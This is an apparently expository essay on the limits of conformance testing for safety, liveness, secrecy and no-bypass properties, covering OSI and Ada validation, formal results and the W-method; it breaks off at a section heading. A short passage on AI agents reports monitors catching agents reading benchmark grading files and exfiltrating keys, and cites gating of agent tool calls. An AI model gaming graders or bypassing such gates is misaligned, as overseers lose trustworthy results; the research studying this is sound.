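# What conformance test suites can and cannot establish about safety invariants

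## What a conformance suite is and what a pass claims

A conformance test suite is a finite set of tests, derived from a specification, that a product must pass before its supplier can call it conformant. Standards bodies and government buyers have relied on such suites since the 1980s, especially for network protocols and programming languages. A tester runs the suite against the implementation under test (the product or part being tested), compares each response with what the specification requires, and writes a report. The specification nearly always covers more situations than the suite can test. For example, a protocol standard specifies what a product must do after every possible sequence of messages, and these sequences can be any length.

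Buyers and suppliers nevertheless make universal claims on the basis of a pass, such as that no action ever gets past a certain check or that every request eventually gets an answer. Judging these claims requires a few terms, illustrated here with a lift. A *trace* is the recorded sequence of inputs and outputs, or of states, in one run of a system, for example "call from floor 3, doors close, car rises, doors open". A *safety property* is a claim that something bad never happens, such as "the lift never moves with its doors open". Any violation appears in a finite part of a trace, so an observer can identify when it occurred. An *invariant*, the most common form of safety property, is a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach, such as "whenever the doors are open, the motor is off". A *liveness property* is a claim that something good eventually happens, such as "every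 call eventually brings the lift". No finite trace can violate it, because the lift may still be on its way. The distinction between safety and liveness has an exact mathematical definition, which determines what a finite test can refute.

A *no-bypass property* is the claim that every action of a given kind passes through a given check before it takes effect, as in "every payment goes through the fraud check before the money moves". To test that example, a tester must be able to observe the transfers of money as well as the fraud check.

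### A gate and its faulty copy

Most of the difficulties appear even in a very small machine, such as a gate that controls a sensitive action. The gate has two states, Locked and Approved, and starts in Locked. It accepts two inputs (approve and run) and gives three outputs (ok, refused and done).

| State | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | approve | ok | Approved |
| Locked | run | refused | Locked |
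| Approved | approve | ok | Approved |
| Approved | run | done | Locked |

The invariant is that no run succeeds without an approval since the last successful run. One approval allows one successful run, and two approvals in a row still allow only one. Expressed as a condition on states, the invariant is that whenever the gate would return "done" for a run, there is an approval that no run has used up.

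Suppose a faulty version counts refusals. After three in a row, it lets the fourth run through, answers done, and resets the counter to zero. Perhaps a programmer meant to raise an alarm at that point and left in the wrong branch. This version has five states: Approved, and four variants of Locked with the counter at zero, one, two or three. An approval followed by a run also resets the counter to zero.

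A sensible tester might write four tests for the gate. A `run` at the start should give `refused`. `approve, run` should give `ok, done`. `approve, approve, run` should give `ok, ok, done`. `approve, run, run` should give `ok, done, refused`, which checks that an approval cannot be reused. Together these tests exercise every row of the table, and the faulty gate passes all four. Of the sixteen possible input sequences of length four, exactly one, four runs from the start, produces different outputs from the two gates. The specification has no counter, so nothing in it would lead a tester to try that sequence.

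### From a standard to a verdict

The fullest account of how to test conformance comes from Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), an international effort to standardise network protocols so that computers from different makers could exchange data. CCITT, the telephone administrations' standards committee, adopted the general method in 1988 as Recommendation X.290, and its successor ITU-T (1995) issued the edition that ITU-T's catalogue lists as in force. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (1994), better known as 9646-1, is technically aligned with X.290. Internet protocols have largely replaced OSI's, but ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, still uses OSI's vocabulary in its testing glossary.

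The work begins with the requirements. Some apply to every product, some apply only under stated conditions, and some apply only if the supplier chooses to implement an option. ITU-T also separates static requirements, which limit the combinations of capabilities a product may have, from dynamic ones, which define the observable behaviour the protocol permits. For the gate, a static requirement would be that it accept both inputs, and the table above gives the dynamic requirements. Requirements can also be negative, meaning that they forbid something, as the gate's invariant does.

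The OSI reference model requires real systems to conform only in their external behaviour and leaves the internals to the implementor. If a gate contains a hidden counter, the only breach is the "done" it outputs on the fourth run. This rule is reasonable for an industry in which competitors build the same protocol in different ways, but it also means that testers have no grounds to inspect the internals, where this fault would be easiest to find.

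Next the supplier fills in a questionnaire, the Protocol Implementation Conformance Statement (PICS), listing the product's capabilities and options. Slides from ITU compare it with asking whether a car has an ignition system and a steering wheel. The laboratory first checks the answers on paper against the static requirements, then uses them to select tests. According to ITU-T, the PICS is meant to let the laboratory test a system against the relevant requirements "and against those requirements only". Capability tests therefore cover the mandatory features and the options that the supplier claims; ISO/IEC add in a note that these tests do not check options that the supplier declares unsupported. If the gate's standard allowed an optional emergency override, and a supplier answered "not supported" but shipped the override anyway, no capability test would check for it, and a no-bypass claim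 would depend on the supplier's word.

A second form, the Protocol Implementation Extra Information for Testing (PIXIT), gives the laboratory the information it needs to run the tests, such as addresses, timer values and details of the test set-up. In ETSI's *Telecommunications and Internet Protocol Harmonization Over Networks (TIPHON) Release 3* (2002), a suite for an internet telephony protocol, the form has fields for network ports, identifiers, bandwidth figures and timers. Where the PICS declares a range of values for a parameter, the PIXIT can specify a single value, which every relevant test then uses unless its purpose is to vary that parameter. The PIXIT also helps the laboratory work out which declared capabilities are untestable.

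Tests start as *test purposes*, each a prose statement of one objective, normally tied to a single requirement. One purpose for the gate might be to "verify that the gate refuses a second run after a single approval". The suite's designers turn each purpose into an *abstract test case*, written in a standard notation and without reference to any particular equipment. It has a preamble that brings the product into the right state (approve, then run), a body that performs the test (run again), and, where necessary, a postamble that returns the product to a stable state. The abstract case also fixes the verdict in advance for each outcome the designers foresee. Here, the product passes if the gate refuses the second run and fails if the run is done. An engineer then turns the abstract case into an *executable* one for a specific test system, and the laboratory fills in the parameters from the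 two forms.

ISO/IEC want each test case to be able to run in isolation, starting and finishing in an idle state that does not depend on earlier tests. Laboratories in different countries can then run the same case and compare results. But this assumes that earlier tests do not affect the product's behaviour, which is false for the faulty gate. If the laboratory restarts the gate between tests, the counter is always at zero and the single-run test passes every time. If the laboratory repeats that test four times without restarting the gate, the results are refused, refused, refused, done. This reveals the fault only by accident, and a busy engineer could easily put the result down to a flaky test. ITU-T concede that a laboratory may not be able to reproduce identical outcomes over a complete suite, and ask test designers and laboratories to minimize such variation. That is generally good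 advice, but when a fault depends on earlier runs, the variation is evidence of the fault.

Suites also contain *negative tests*, which send forbidden or unexpected input and expect a refusal or some other correct reaction. ETSI sorts the telephony tests into valid ones, inopportune ones (a message of a type that the product does not expect in its current state) and syntactically invalid ones (a message that arrives at the right moment but with the wrong encoding). Of the 111 basic-call tests for a terminal, 41 are valid, 37 inopportune and 33 syntactically invalid, so 70 test the response to something wrong. A run message sent to a locked gate is inopportune, and the gate's invariant is largely about how the gate responds to it. But the usual negative test sends only one wrong message in one state, and the faulty gate handles up to three correctly, so such a test would miss the fault.

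What a tester can conclude also depends on where the tester can send inputs or watch outputs. Each such place is called a *point of control and observation*. ITU-T describes two sets of interactions, one above the product and one below it, and defines test methods by which of them the tester can reach. The local and distributed methods use a point on each side, while the coordinated and remote methods use only the lower one, on the network side. Suppliers do not have to give testers access to the upper boundary, and the standard calls activity there "hidden" when it can be neither controlled nor observed. The telephony suite uses the remote method.

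Suppose the gate stands in front of a payment system and the tester sees only the gate's answers. A gate that replies "refused" but sends the payment anyway would pass every test in the suite. So would a system with a correct gate and a second route to the payment system that bypasses the gate. More tests of the gate's answers, however well designed, would not reveal either fault, because those answers don't show which payments reach the payment system.

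Running a test case then yields one of three verdicts. ITU-T defines a *pass* as an outcome that "gives evidence of conformance" to the requirement in the test purpose and is valid under the specification. A *fail* either "demonstrates non-conformance" or contains at least one invalid event. *Inconclusive* covers outcomes that support neither verdict, as might happen if the approval service were down and the preamble never got the gate into Approved. A pass is only evidence because it shows that the gate behaved correctly in one trace, while a single trace in which a run succeeds without approval is enough to refute the gate's invariant. If the laboratory finds an error in the test itself, it records a test case error, which is not a verdict on the product.

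The report comes last and is worded even more carefully. In the model forms in ETSI (1992), the laboratory strikes out words in a prepared sentence about the product. The better of the two possible results is that conformance assessment has not shown the product to be non-conforming. The forms have no wording that says the product conforms. A decade later, ETSI's telephony suite offered the same choice: the product either has or "has not been shown by conformance assessment to be non-conforming".

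The status line reports non-conformance only if a test gets a fail verdict or the PICS does not match the static requirements. Inconclusive verdicts don't affect it, and neither do tests that the laboratory never ran because its equipment did not implement them. Both appear in the body of the report, but a reader who stops at the status line will miss them. The 1992 ETSI forms also limit the results to the particular product, on the dates of testing, with the functions in the PICS and the configuration in the PIXIT. They state that the report may list the tests in a different order from the one in which the laboratory ran them, and refer the reader to the logs. A reader would need those logs to interpret the results for a product like the faulty gate, whose answer depends on what came before.

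### What the OSI standard disclaims

In the introduction to its OSI conformance testing standard, ITU-T states that most protocols are too complex to test exhaustively, for both technical and economic reasons, and that testing cannot guarantee conformance since "it detects errors rather than their absence". Conformance testing does not assess performance, robustness or reliability, or how a system works internally. It offers at most indirect evidence of whether the protocol itself is well designed. Two products that conform to the same protocol may still fail to work together fully, so ITU-T recommends testing them with each other as well.

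A conformance suite derives its expected answers from the specification, so it tests whether a product matches that document. If the gate's specification omitted the rule that a successful run returns the gate to Locked, a product that let one approval serve for a hundred runs would conform, and a good suite would pass it. A pass is therefore almost no evidence that the specification itself secures the property people care about.

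According to ITU-T, a pass still gives confidence that the product has the required capabilities and behaves consistently "in representative instances of communication". ETSI's model report, which the customer will see, includes nearly the same sentence. ETSI's beginner-level *Advanced Testing Methods (ATM); Tutorial on protocol conformance testing* (1991) states more bluntly that no amount of testing can fully guarantee that products will work together, though a pass gives a reasonable degree of confidence. Such a claim depends mostly on the word "representative". A sample of ordinary exchanges will find many of the faults that occur in ordinary exchanges. It is poorly suited to finding a fault that appears only on the fourth run after three refusals, and sampling typical states has no special benefit for checking an invariant that must hold in every reachable state.

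Buyers who took the disclaimers seriously added other checks to the suite. From August 1990, US federal agencies had to follow a government profile of OSI, GOSIP, when they bought new networking products. *GOSIP Conformance and Interoperation Testing and Registration* (Nightingale, 1991) advised them to require conformance tests from accredited laboratories and to consult public registers of products that had passed. The scheme kept a separate register for interoperability, based on trials against a reference implementation or between pairs of suppliers' products. Nightingale expected conformance tests to catch software errors, and interoperability trials to catch mostly mismatched parameter ranges, incompatible combinations of protocols, and optional functions that one side lacked. Agencies were also to keep the right to test against their own stricter criteria. The scheme thus treated a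 pass as a filter that reduced the work of later checks, not as a guarantee.

### Ada compiler validation

The other long-running programme tested compilers for Ada, a programming language sponsored by the US Department of Defense. A certification body under the department's Ada Joint Program Office issued certificates to compilers that passed an official suite, the Ada Compiler Validation Capability (ACVC). The Ada Validation Facility's *Ada Compiler Validation Summary Report* (1995) for a compiler called AdaMagic, version 2.0, names the workstation the compiler ran on and the machine it produced code for, a Raytheon weapons control computer. The certificate was issued on 17 October 1995 and expired on 31 March 1998.

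The suite had strengths. Some of its tests were legal programs that checked their own results and reported passed, failed or not applicable. The language rules often allowed a compiler to optimise away the feature under test, so the designers wrote special functions to prevent this. The class B tests were negative tests, which required the compiler to reject programs containing illegal code. The tester read the compiler's listing to make sure that the compiler had flagged every violation and none of the legal code nearby.

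By the time of the AdaMagic tests, the certification body had withdrawn 313 tests from version 2.0 as incorrect because they had an invalid objective, failed to meet their objective, or misused the language. Another 241 tests, which exercised file operations, did not apply to AdaMagic because its target machine did not support external files. Version 2.0 was also used during a transition between two editions of the language, and a compiler could pass it by passing only the basic tests, most of which came from the older edition. To learn what a certificate covered, a reader had to check its attachment.

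The Ada Validation Facility warns in the preface to its report that validation does not ensure that an implementation is free of other nonconformities. The results apply only to the computers, operating systems and compiler versions named in the report, so a compiler could need a separate report for each machine. The facility's *Ada Compiler Validation Summary Report* (1989) for the IntegrAda 4.1.0 compiler covers a KayPro 386, and another of its reports covers the same compiler on a Compaq Deskpro 286. Suppliers could also register derived implementations on the basis of an earlier validation, so not every validated compiler had been tested separately at the facility.

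The glossary of the 1995 report usefully distinguishes conformity from compliance. *Conformity* means that a product fulfils all the specified requirements. *Compliance* of an Ada implementation means its ability to pass a version of the ACVC. Testing established compliance, which covers only a compiler's behaviour on a list of programs. In everyday use, people took "validated" to mean conformity, which covers everything the language standard requires.

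One such case came up in an Ada newsgroup in April 1999. A correspondent had heard that a space project might use an unvalidated combination of compiler and operating system, and thought that a validated one might save the project from having to check the compiled code. Robert Dewar (1999), whose company sold the compiler, called this idea "seriously flawed". He replied that a validated compiler had passed a particular and "very incomplete" set of tests, and that nobody knew how to write a complete set for a compiler. His company ran a much larger suite before each delivery, and the official tests were a shrinking part of it. Dewar had a commercial interest in playing down validation for that project, since validating another platform would have cost somebody money. But his company validated its mainstream products and sold validation as a service, and his description agrees with the certification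 body's preface.

In another exchange, Dewar said that validation does help to assess whether a compiler covers the full language, gets the tricky rules right, and is free of improper extensions. He added that a fully conformant compiler could still be a bad one, for instance because of unacceptable capacity limits. Freedom from improper extensions is the closest of these properties to a safety invariant. A compiler has an improper extension if it accepts a program that the standard forbids, so freedom from extensions is a claim about every possible illegal program. The class B tests contain a few of these programs. In a passage that Thomas quotes, Dewar accepts that black-box testing, which examines only inputs and outputs, cannot find extensions systematically, and he thinks inspecting the compiler's code is impractical as well. For this part of the claim, the programme relied on a signed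 declaration of conformance, in which the supplier stated that it had no knowledge of deliberate deviations from the standard other than the omission of features.

For extensions that a supplier adds on purpose, a signed statement is probably better evidence than a few more tests, since somebody at the company knows about them. But a statement doesn't reveal deviations that nobody intended. The gate that gives way after three refusals would be one of these, and its supplier could sign the statement in good faith.

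## Which properties a finite test can refute

The terms *safety* and *liveness* come from research on programs in which several processes run at once. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) pointed out that such a program has too many possible execution sequences to test them all. He wrote that proving it correct requires proving two types of claim: that something will not happen (safety) and that something must happen (liveness). These generalise two older notions, partial correctness (if a program stops, its answer is right) and termination (the program does stop). Lamport later explained that the older notions were too narrow because few multiprocess programs were meant to stop.

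Lamport's first definitions were informal. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave exact ones. They model an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and if a program stops, they repeat its last state forever. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its executions belong to the set. Write σ for an execution, σᵢ for its first i states, α for any finite sequence of states and β for any infinite one. Then:

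- P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is an i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is a β such that αβ is in P.

Once an execution violates a safety property, no continuation can make it satisfy that property, whereas any finite execution can be continued in a way that satisfies a given liveness property.

When the faulty gate answers `done` to the fourth run in a row, the trace refutes the invariant permanently, because a later approval can't undo the violation. The inputs `approve, run` with the answers `ok, done` contain no violation. But after this trace the gate could behave correctly forever or soon let an unapproved run through, and the tester doesn't know which the product would do. The same is true of a trace with a million correct answers.

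Suppose the standard also requires that every input eventually gets an answer. A test cannot refute this requirement by waiting, however long it runs, because the answer may still come. A trace in which the gate answers does not confirm the requirement either, because the next input may never get an answer. Some liveness properties require only a single event, such as "the gate eventually finishes starting up". A trace that contains the event shows that the property holds for that run, but not that it holds for every run of the product.

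Many requirements mix the two types. A test can refute only the first half of "The gate refuses every run until an approval arrives, and an approval does arrive." Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P of single executions is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part contains every execution whose finite beginnings all have some continuation in P. The liveness part contains P and every execution outside the safety part, so an execution in both parts must be in P. The liveness part is a liveness property because any finite beginning either has a continuation in P or has already broken the safety part, in which case all its continuations are in the liveness part. A finite trace can therefore refute only the safety part of a requirement.

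The wording of a standard can hide a safety requirement. Alpern and Schneider also proved that any property is the intersection of two liveness properties if the system has at least two states. For instance, the gate's invariant follows from two clauses: "either no run succeeds without an approval, or the gate eventually stays in Locked forever", and "either no run succeeds without an approval, or the gate eventually stays in Approved forever". No finite trace violates either clause alone, but the four-run trace violates the two together. Nobody would write a standard like this on purpose, but a test purpose normally covers one requirement at a time, so a suite can miss a violation that appears only when the tester reads several requirements together.

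### Deadlines in place of "eventually"

The usual way to test liveness is to set a deadline. "Every request gets an answer within two seconds" is a safety property because once a request has waited longer than that, nothing later can undo the violation. In a conformance suite, the timer values in the PIXIT can serve as these deadlines.

Microsoft's *Find liveness bugs effectively*, a guide to its testing tool Coyote, describes a way to test liveness properties with finite runs. The programmer marks states as "hot" while the program still has a result to produce and "cold" once it has produced it. A violation would be an infinite run that never gets back to a cold state. Coyote cannot produce an infinite run, so the programmer gives an expected run length of N steps, and the tool reports a liveness bug if a run stays hot for more than 5N steps.

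Choosing N takes some trial and error. On a sample coffee machine program, 40 runs with N at 200 took between 153 and 1,066 steps, and 95% of them went over 200. Another 40 runs with N at 1,000 took between 88 and 2,411 steps, and 27.5% went over 1,000. Coyote found no bugs in either batch. But with N at 200, a run like the longest in the second batch could have triggered a false report if it had stayed hot for more than 1,000 steps in a row.

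A deadline can fail a system that is slow but correct if the laboratory chose the deadline and the standard says only that the system must answer "eventually". If the standard itself sets the deadline, a slow system does not conform. In both cases, the requirement applies to every request, but a pass covers only the requests in the test. For example, a gate that hangs when its log file fills up after 10,000 answers would pass a suite of 500 tests with every answer on time.

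A test can sometimes demonstrate a liveness violation without a deadline. If a program returns to exactly the same state without making progress, it can repeat the same loop forever. Researchers call such a trace a *lasso*. The loop must also be fair, meaning that every process able to run gets a turn, because a real system is unlikely to starve a process forever. It is hard to know that the state is the same, because the state of a distributed program includes every process, every message in transit and perhaps part of the operating system. In *Lasso Detection using Partial-State Caching*, Mudduluru, Deligiannis and colleagues consider it arguably impossible to capture all this in a real system. Their tool compares only part of the state and replays a suspected loop many times before it reports a bug. Model checkers can look for lassos directly, since they work on models whose complete state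 they can store. A conformance laboratory sees only external behaviour, so it has to use deadlines.

### Properties that compare runs

Secrecy requirements don't fit this scheme, because no single trace violates them. Suppose the gate must always give the same replies to the same requests, whichever manager is on duty, so that nobody can work out who it is. If it answers the same request for an unapproved run with "refused, code 7" when Alice is on duty and "refused, code 8" when Bob is, the two traces together violate the requirement. Neither trace violates it alone, because a gate that always used the same code, whether 7 or 8, would not reveal who was on duty.

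In *Hyperproperties* (2009), Clarkson and Schneider call requirements of this kind hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of such sets, so it specifies which whole systems are acceptable. Safety and liveness both have counterparts among hyperproperties. A safety hyperproperty is one that a finite set of finite traces can refute. The tester collects these traces by resetting and rerunning the system. If k traces are always enough, the hyperproperty is *k-safety*, and the rule about Alice and Bob is 2-safety. Clarkson and Schneider also prove that checking a k-safety requirement on one system amounts to checking an ordinary safety property on k copies running side by side.

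A laboratory can therefore test for this kind of leak, but only with test cases that compare runs. In the OSI method, each test case has its own verdicts, fixed in advance, so both traces of the gate would pass unless the designers put the two runs into a single case.

A tester cannot refute some other requirements on whole systems, even by comparing runs. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is that the mean response time over all executions must be below one second. A tester who has measured a thousand slow responses cannot rule out that enough fast ones in other runs bring the mean below the limit. Generalised noninterference, a secrecy policy for systems that behave partly at random, cannot be refuted this way either. It requires that for any two runs there is a third with the secret inputs of the first and the publicly visible events of the second. A tester who has not seen this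 third run cannot conclude that it doesn't exist.

A product can also conform to a secure specification and still leak a secret. Clarkson and Schneider describe a specification that lets a system output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the specification is secure. But a product that always outputs the secret bit still conforms, because the specification permits each of its traces, and a suite that judges traces one by one would be right to pass it. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the logics since developed for stating requirements such as secrecy and the algorithms for monitoring them.

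### Where no-bypass belongs

A no-bypass property looks like an ordinary safety property. If the trace records every check and every effect, the "bad thing" is an effect with no check before it, such as money leaving an account before any fraud check. Access control requires every operation to match the requester's rights, and Clarkson and Schneider classify it as a safety property for a similar reason.

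However, no-bypass is a safety property only for an observer whose trace records every channel through which the action can take effect. If a payment can take a second route that the tester does not observe, a bypass by that route never appears in the trace, and no finite trace can refute the no-bypass claim.

Theories of enforcement can assume that no action bypasses the gate. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies gates that decide on each tool call of an AI agent, such as a request to send an email or transfer money, before it takes effect. Given reliable answers to the questions its policy depends on, a deterministic gate can enforce exactly those safety policies whose acceptable finite traces it can recognise, leaving aside a policy that permits nothing. It cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it cannot recall a payment once it has gone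 out, and blocking the payment would also block customers who would have confirmed. The effects in Ray's model are all actions that the gate allowed or substituted, so the model leaves out any action that bypasses the gate. The theorem therefore assumes that there is no bypass, and somebody has to establish this separately for a real product.

Where a test observes an agent makes a large practical difference. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, give the example of an agent that runs a script which reads private keys and uploads them. The agent's own log records one command and none of the files or hosts involved. Their tool records the system calls (requests to the operating system) made by the agent and every process it starts. A single such call is enough to show that the agent broke a prohibition. Among tasks where all three runs of an agent had passed tests of the final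 result, they found that the agent had read the benchmark's grading files in 7% of cases.

System calls can show that an agent contacted a host, but not what that host did next. To claim no-bypass, the tester has to argue from the product's design that the list of observed channels is complete, because no number of traces can establish that.

### Pérez-Acle's theorem

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows to what extent other finite evidence, such as an analysis of the code, can clear programs that testing cannot. A gatekeeper receives a program's code and may read and run it with no time limit. The programs are deterministic and have unlimited time and memory. The paper considers three rules separately: never perform a forbidden operation, publish the same sequence whichever value a secret bit has, and eventually answer every input.

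Pérez-Acle calls a category of programs *confirmable* if some procedure eventually accepts every member and never accepts anything else. The unsafe programs are confirmable, since the gatekeeper can run a program and wait for the forbidden operation, but the safe programs are not. For the secrecy and answering properties, neither the compliant nor the violating programs are confirmable.

The proof for safety uses a program that simulates another computation and performs the forbidden operation only if that computation finishes. The program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. A procedure that could confirm that every safe program is safe could therefore also recognize every computation that runs forever, which Turing's work on the halting problem rules out. For example, a short program could search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and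 perform the forbidden operation if it finds one. This program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true. It passed Pérez-Acle's tests at every length up to a million steps.

A finite test can refute secrecy in fewer cases here than in the example of Alice and Bob, because Pérez-Acle's observer sees no clock and cannot tell a program that has stopped from one that is slow. Two runs that publish different values still expose a leak. But if one run has published a 0 and the other has published nothing, the second may still publish a 0, so the difference does not establish a leak.

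The theorem covers every procedure that works from finite evidence, including test suites. It rules out a single method that would prove every safe program safe, but it does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular gate is safe.

Pérez-Acle also characterises the rules about visible behaviour that finite evidence can confirm. These are the rules that a finite record of events, on finitely many inputs, can confirm, provided that a machine can list the records that would do so. One example is "The program calls the audit hook on input 0", which a single test can confirm for a deterministic program. Pérez-Acle advises rule writers to phrase rules this way if they want certifiable compliance. The advice is sound, but a call on input 0 is a much weaker guarantee than a call before every write.

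A simpler construction is enough for tests that stop after a fixed number of steps. A program counts down from a number d and then performs the forbidden operation at step 2d + 3. If the test runs for 1,000 steps, setting d to 499 puts the violation at step 1,001. A longer test catches this program but misses one with a larger d. The faulty gate uses a similar counter that only goes up to three. Testing more inputs doesn't solve the problem either, because a program can answer every input within three steps except for one, on which it runs forever. Its author can choose an input that is not in the suite.

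Pérez-Acle examined how often this would matter for programs that nobody designed to defeat a test, using 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and the median first violation came between steps 2 and 6 at every length. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

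Lengthening the secrecy test beyond 64 steps did not reduce the share of compliant programs that it wrongly failed, which stayed between 0.03% and 0.37% depending on program length. At 4,096 steps, it wrongly failed 5,434 programs. Each published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one run was always ahead when the test compared them. Like the slow but correct system, these programs comply but fail the test, and in their case no deadline is long enough to prevent the error.

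Pérez-Acle's conclusion that the obstruction to checking safety is "adversarial rather than typical" is right for these random programs. But the error counts exclude programs whose behaviour the analysis could not settle, and these could include programs with very late violations. The programs were also tiny, with three registers and constants up to 7. Programmers put counters, retry limits and expiry dates into real products, so delayed faults may well be more common there than in random code, even when nobody intends harm.

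### Finite memory

The impossibility depends on unlimited memory, which no real product has. A program with m bits of state that runs without further input has at most 2ᵐ configurations. If it has not performed the forbidden operation after 2ᵐ steps, it has repeated a configuration and will never perform it. In principle, a checker can always determine whether such a program performs the operation. Pérez-Acle correctly classified all 2,744 deterministic three-state models.

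With 64 bits of state, 2ᵐ is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ steps, which would take almost 600 years at a billion steps per second. No checker can avoid such long running times in every case. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. A checker that finishes well within the time limit is wrong about this program, so one that is always right must use roughly the whole limit. In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) reach a similar result for AI agents. With bounds on context, values and running time, the safety of an agent becomes decidable, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. They also show that agents which are provably safe on their own can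 be unsafe as a group, so a pass for each agent does not establish that the group is safe.

These worst-case limits apply to checkers that must always give the right answer, but not to those that may reject whatever they cannot prove safe. The eBPF verifier, which checks extensions to an operating system's kernel, is of the second kind, so it rejects some safe programs. A tester who cannot read the code must also assume a limit on how many states the product has. A finite suite can then be complete for a machine like the gate.

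Without that assumption, a tester who sees only external behaviour can draw the following conclusions from a single test, or from a pair of runs for secrecy.

| Type of property | Example | A failed test shows | A passed test shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, including invariants | No run succeeds without an unused approval | The product violates the property | This trace contains no violation |
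| Liveness | Every request eventually gets an answer | Nothing conclusive, since the answer may still come | The requests in this trace got answers; later ones may not |
| Liveness with a deadline | Every request gets an answer within two seconds | The product missed the deadline, but it may still answer eventually | The product met the deadline in this trace |
| Secrecy that two runs can refute | The same requests get the same replies, whoever is on duty | The product leaks | These two runs do not differ |
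| Claims that unseen runs could rescue | The mean response time over all runs is below one second | Nothing conclusive | Nothing conclusive |
| No-bypass, with every channel in view | Every payment goes through the fraud check first | A payment went out without the check | Every payment in this trace went through the check |
| No-bypass, with some channels hidden | The same | A payment went out without the check on a visible channel | Nothing about the hidden channels |
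| A single event on a fixed input | The program calls the audit hook on input 0 | The call has not come yet | A deterministic program has the property |

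## When a finite suite is complete, and under what assumption

To conclude more than this from passed tests, a tester has to assume something about the product. No finite suite catches every faulty product, as Vaandrager, Fiterău-Broștean and Melse point out in *Completeness of FSM Test Suites Reconsidered* (2024). A product can follow the specification for as many inputs as the longest test has and then depart from it, as the countdown program does.

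Testers therefore state in advance which implementations, including faulty ones, they consider possible. This set is the *fault domain*. A suite is *complete* for a fault domain if every implementation in the domain that passes the suite behaves exactly like the specification on all input sequences, including those far longer than any test. An implementation that passes a complete suite is either correct or outside the domain. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) lists two guarantees in current use, k-completeness and k-A-completeness, which differ only in the fault domain they assume.

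### Combination locks

The fault domain that researchers have studied most contains all machines with at most m states. These machines are deterministic, like the gate. They give one output for each input and always react the same way from the same state. Both the idea and its main difficulty go back to Edward Moore's 1956 paper on thought experiments with such machines. Moore described machines that work like combination locks, where only one sequence of inputs leads to the last state. According to Yannakakis's lecture slides (2006), a tester who doesn't know the combination of a lock with n states and d inputs must try all dⁿ⁻¹ possibilities. A keypad with ten digits and seven states requires a million attempts. The faulty gate is a small lock of this kind, and its combination is four runs in a row.

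Frederick Hennie noticed the same exponential growth in 1964 and wrote that more work was needed to test machines whose number of states "may increase appreciably" through a fault. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow in 1978 independently found what is now called the W-method, which keeps the suite reasonably small as long as there are few extra states.

### The W-method on the gate

Write *a* for approve, *r* for run and ε for the empty sequence. The W-method builds each test from three parts:

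- P is a set of sequences that together reach every state of the specification and then exercise every transition. For the gate, ε reaches Locked and *a* reaches Approved. Adding each input to each of these gives P = {ε, *a*, *r*, *aa*, *ar*}.
- I^(≤k) is the set of all sequences of at most k inputs, where k is the number of extra states that the tester allows for.
- W is a set of sequences whose outputs distinguish every pair of states in the specification. The gate needs only *r*, which gives "refused" in Locked and "done" in Approved.

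The suite P·I^(≤k)·W contains every combination of a sequence from P, a sequence from I^(≤k) and a sequence from W, in that order. (Some authors put only the state-reaching sequences in the first set and allow k + 1 inputs in the middle, which produces the same suite.) The laboratory restarts the product before each test.

With k = 0, the combinations are *r*, *ar*, *rr*, *aar* and *arr*. The first two are the beginnings of longer tests, so the laboratory needs only *rr*, *aar* and *arr*. If the product has at most two states, these three tests determine its whole table. A run at the start is refused and a run after an approval succeeds, so the product must be in different states at those two points. These are its only two states, so the result of any later run shows which one it was in before that run. *rr* shows that a refused run leaves it in Locked, *aar* that a second approval leaves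 it in Approved, and *arr* that a successful run returns it to Locked. Of the 1,296 possible tables with two states, two inputs and three outputs, only the correct one passes all three tests.

The "sensible" tester's four tests, *r*, *ar*, *aar* and *arr*, don't check which state the gate is in after it refuses a run at the start. A two-state gate that refuses the first run but moves to Approved anyway would pass all four, and its second run would succeed without approval, which the test *rr* would detect.

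For larger k, the guarantee follows from counting states. Suppose the specification has n states, all distinguishable by W, and a product with at most n + k states passes. The product's responses to W show that the n sequences that reach the specification's states lead to n different states of the product, which leaves at most k others. Each further input step outwards from the known states reaches at least one new state until no reachable states remain, so every state the product can reach is at most k inputs away from a known one.

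Applying any input in any of these states takes the product to a state that some other sequence in the suite also reaches. The product therefore gives the same answers to W both times. Both sets of answers match the specification, so the specification must also answer W the same way at both points. Because W distinguishes all the specification's states, the specification must be in the same state both times. The product and the specification therefore continue to match after every further input.

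| Extra states allowed (k) | Largest product covered | Tests to run on the gate | Result for the faulty gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 states | 3 | Passes |
| 1 | 3 states | 6 | Passes |
| 2 | 4 states | 12 | Fails one test, *rrrr* |
| 3 | 5 states | 24 | Fails two tests, *rrrrr* and *arrrrr* |

The faulty gate has five states, three more than the specification, so only k = 3 guarantees that the suite will catch it. The suite for k = 2 also catches it, but only because it happens to contain four runs in a row. A tester who stopped at k = 1 would have six passes and a valid proof that the gate is correct if it has at most three states, but that assumption would be false.

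When its assumption holds, the method needs few tests. There are about 577 billion possible tables with five states, two inputs and three outputs, and 24 tests reject every one that behaves differently from the gate. Trying all sequences of six inputs would also be enough, but it would take 64 tests.

### The price of an extra state

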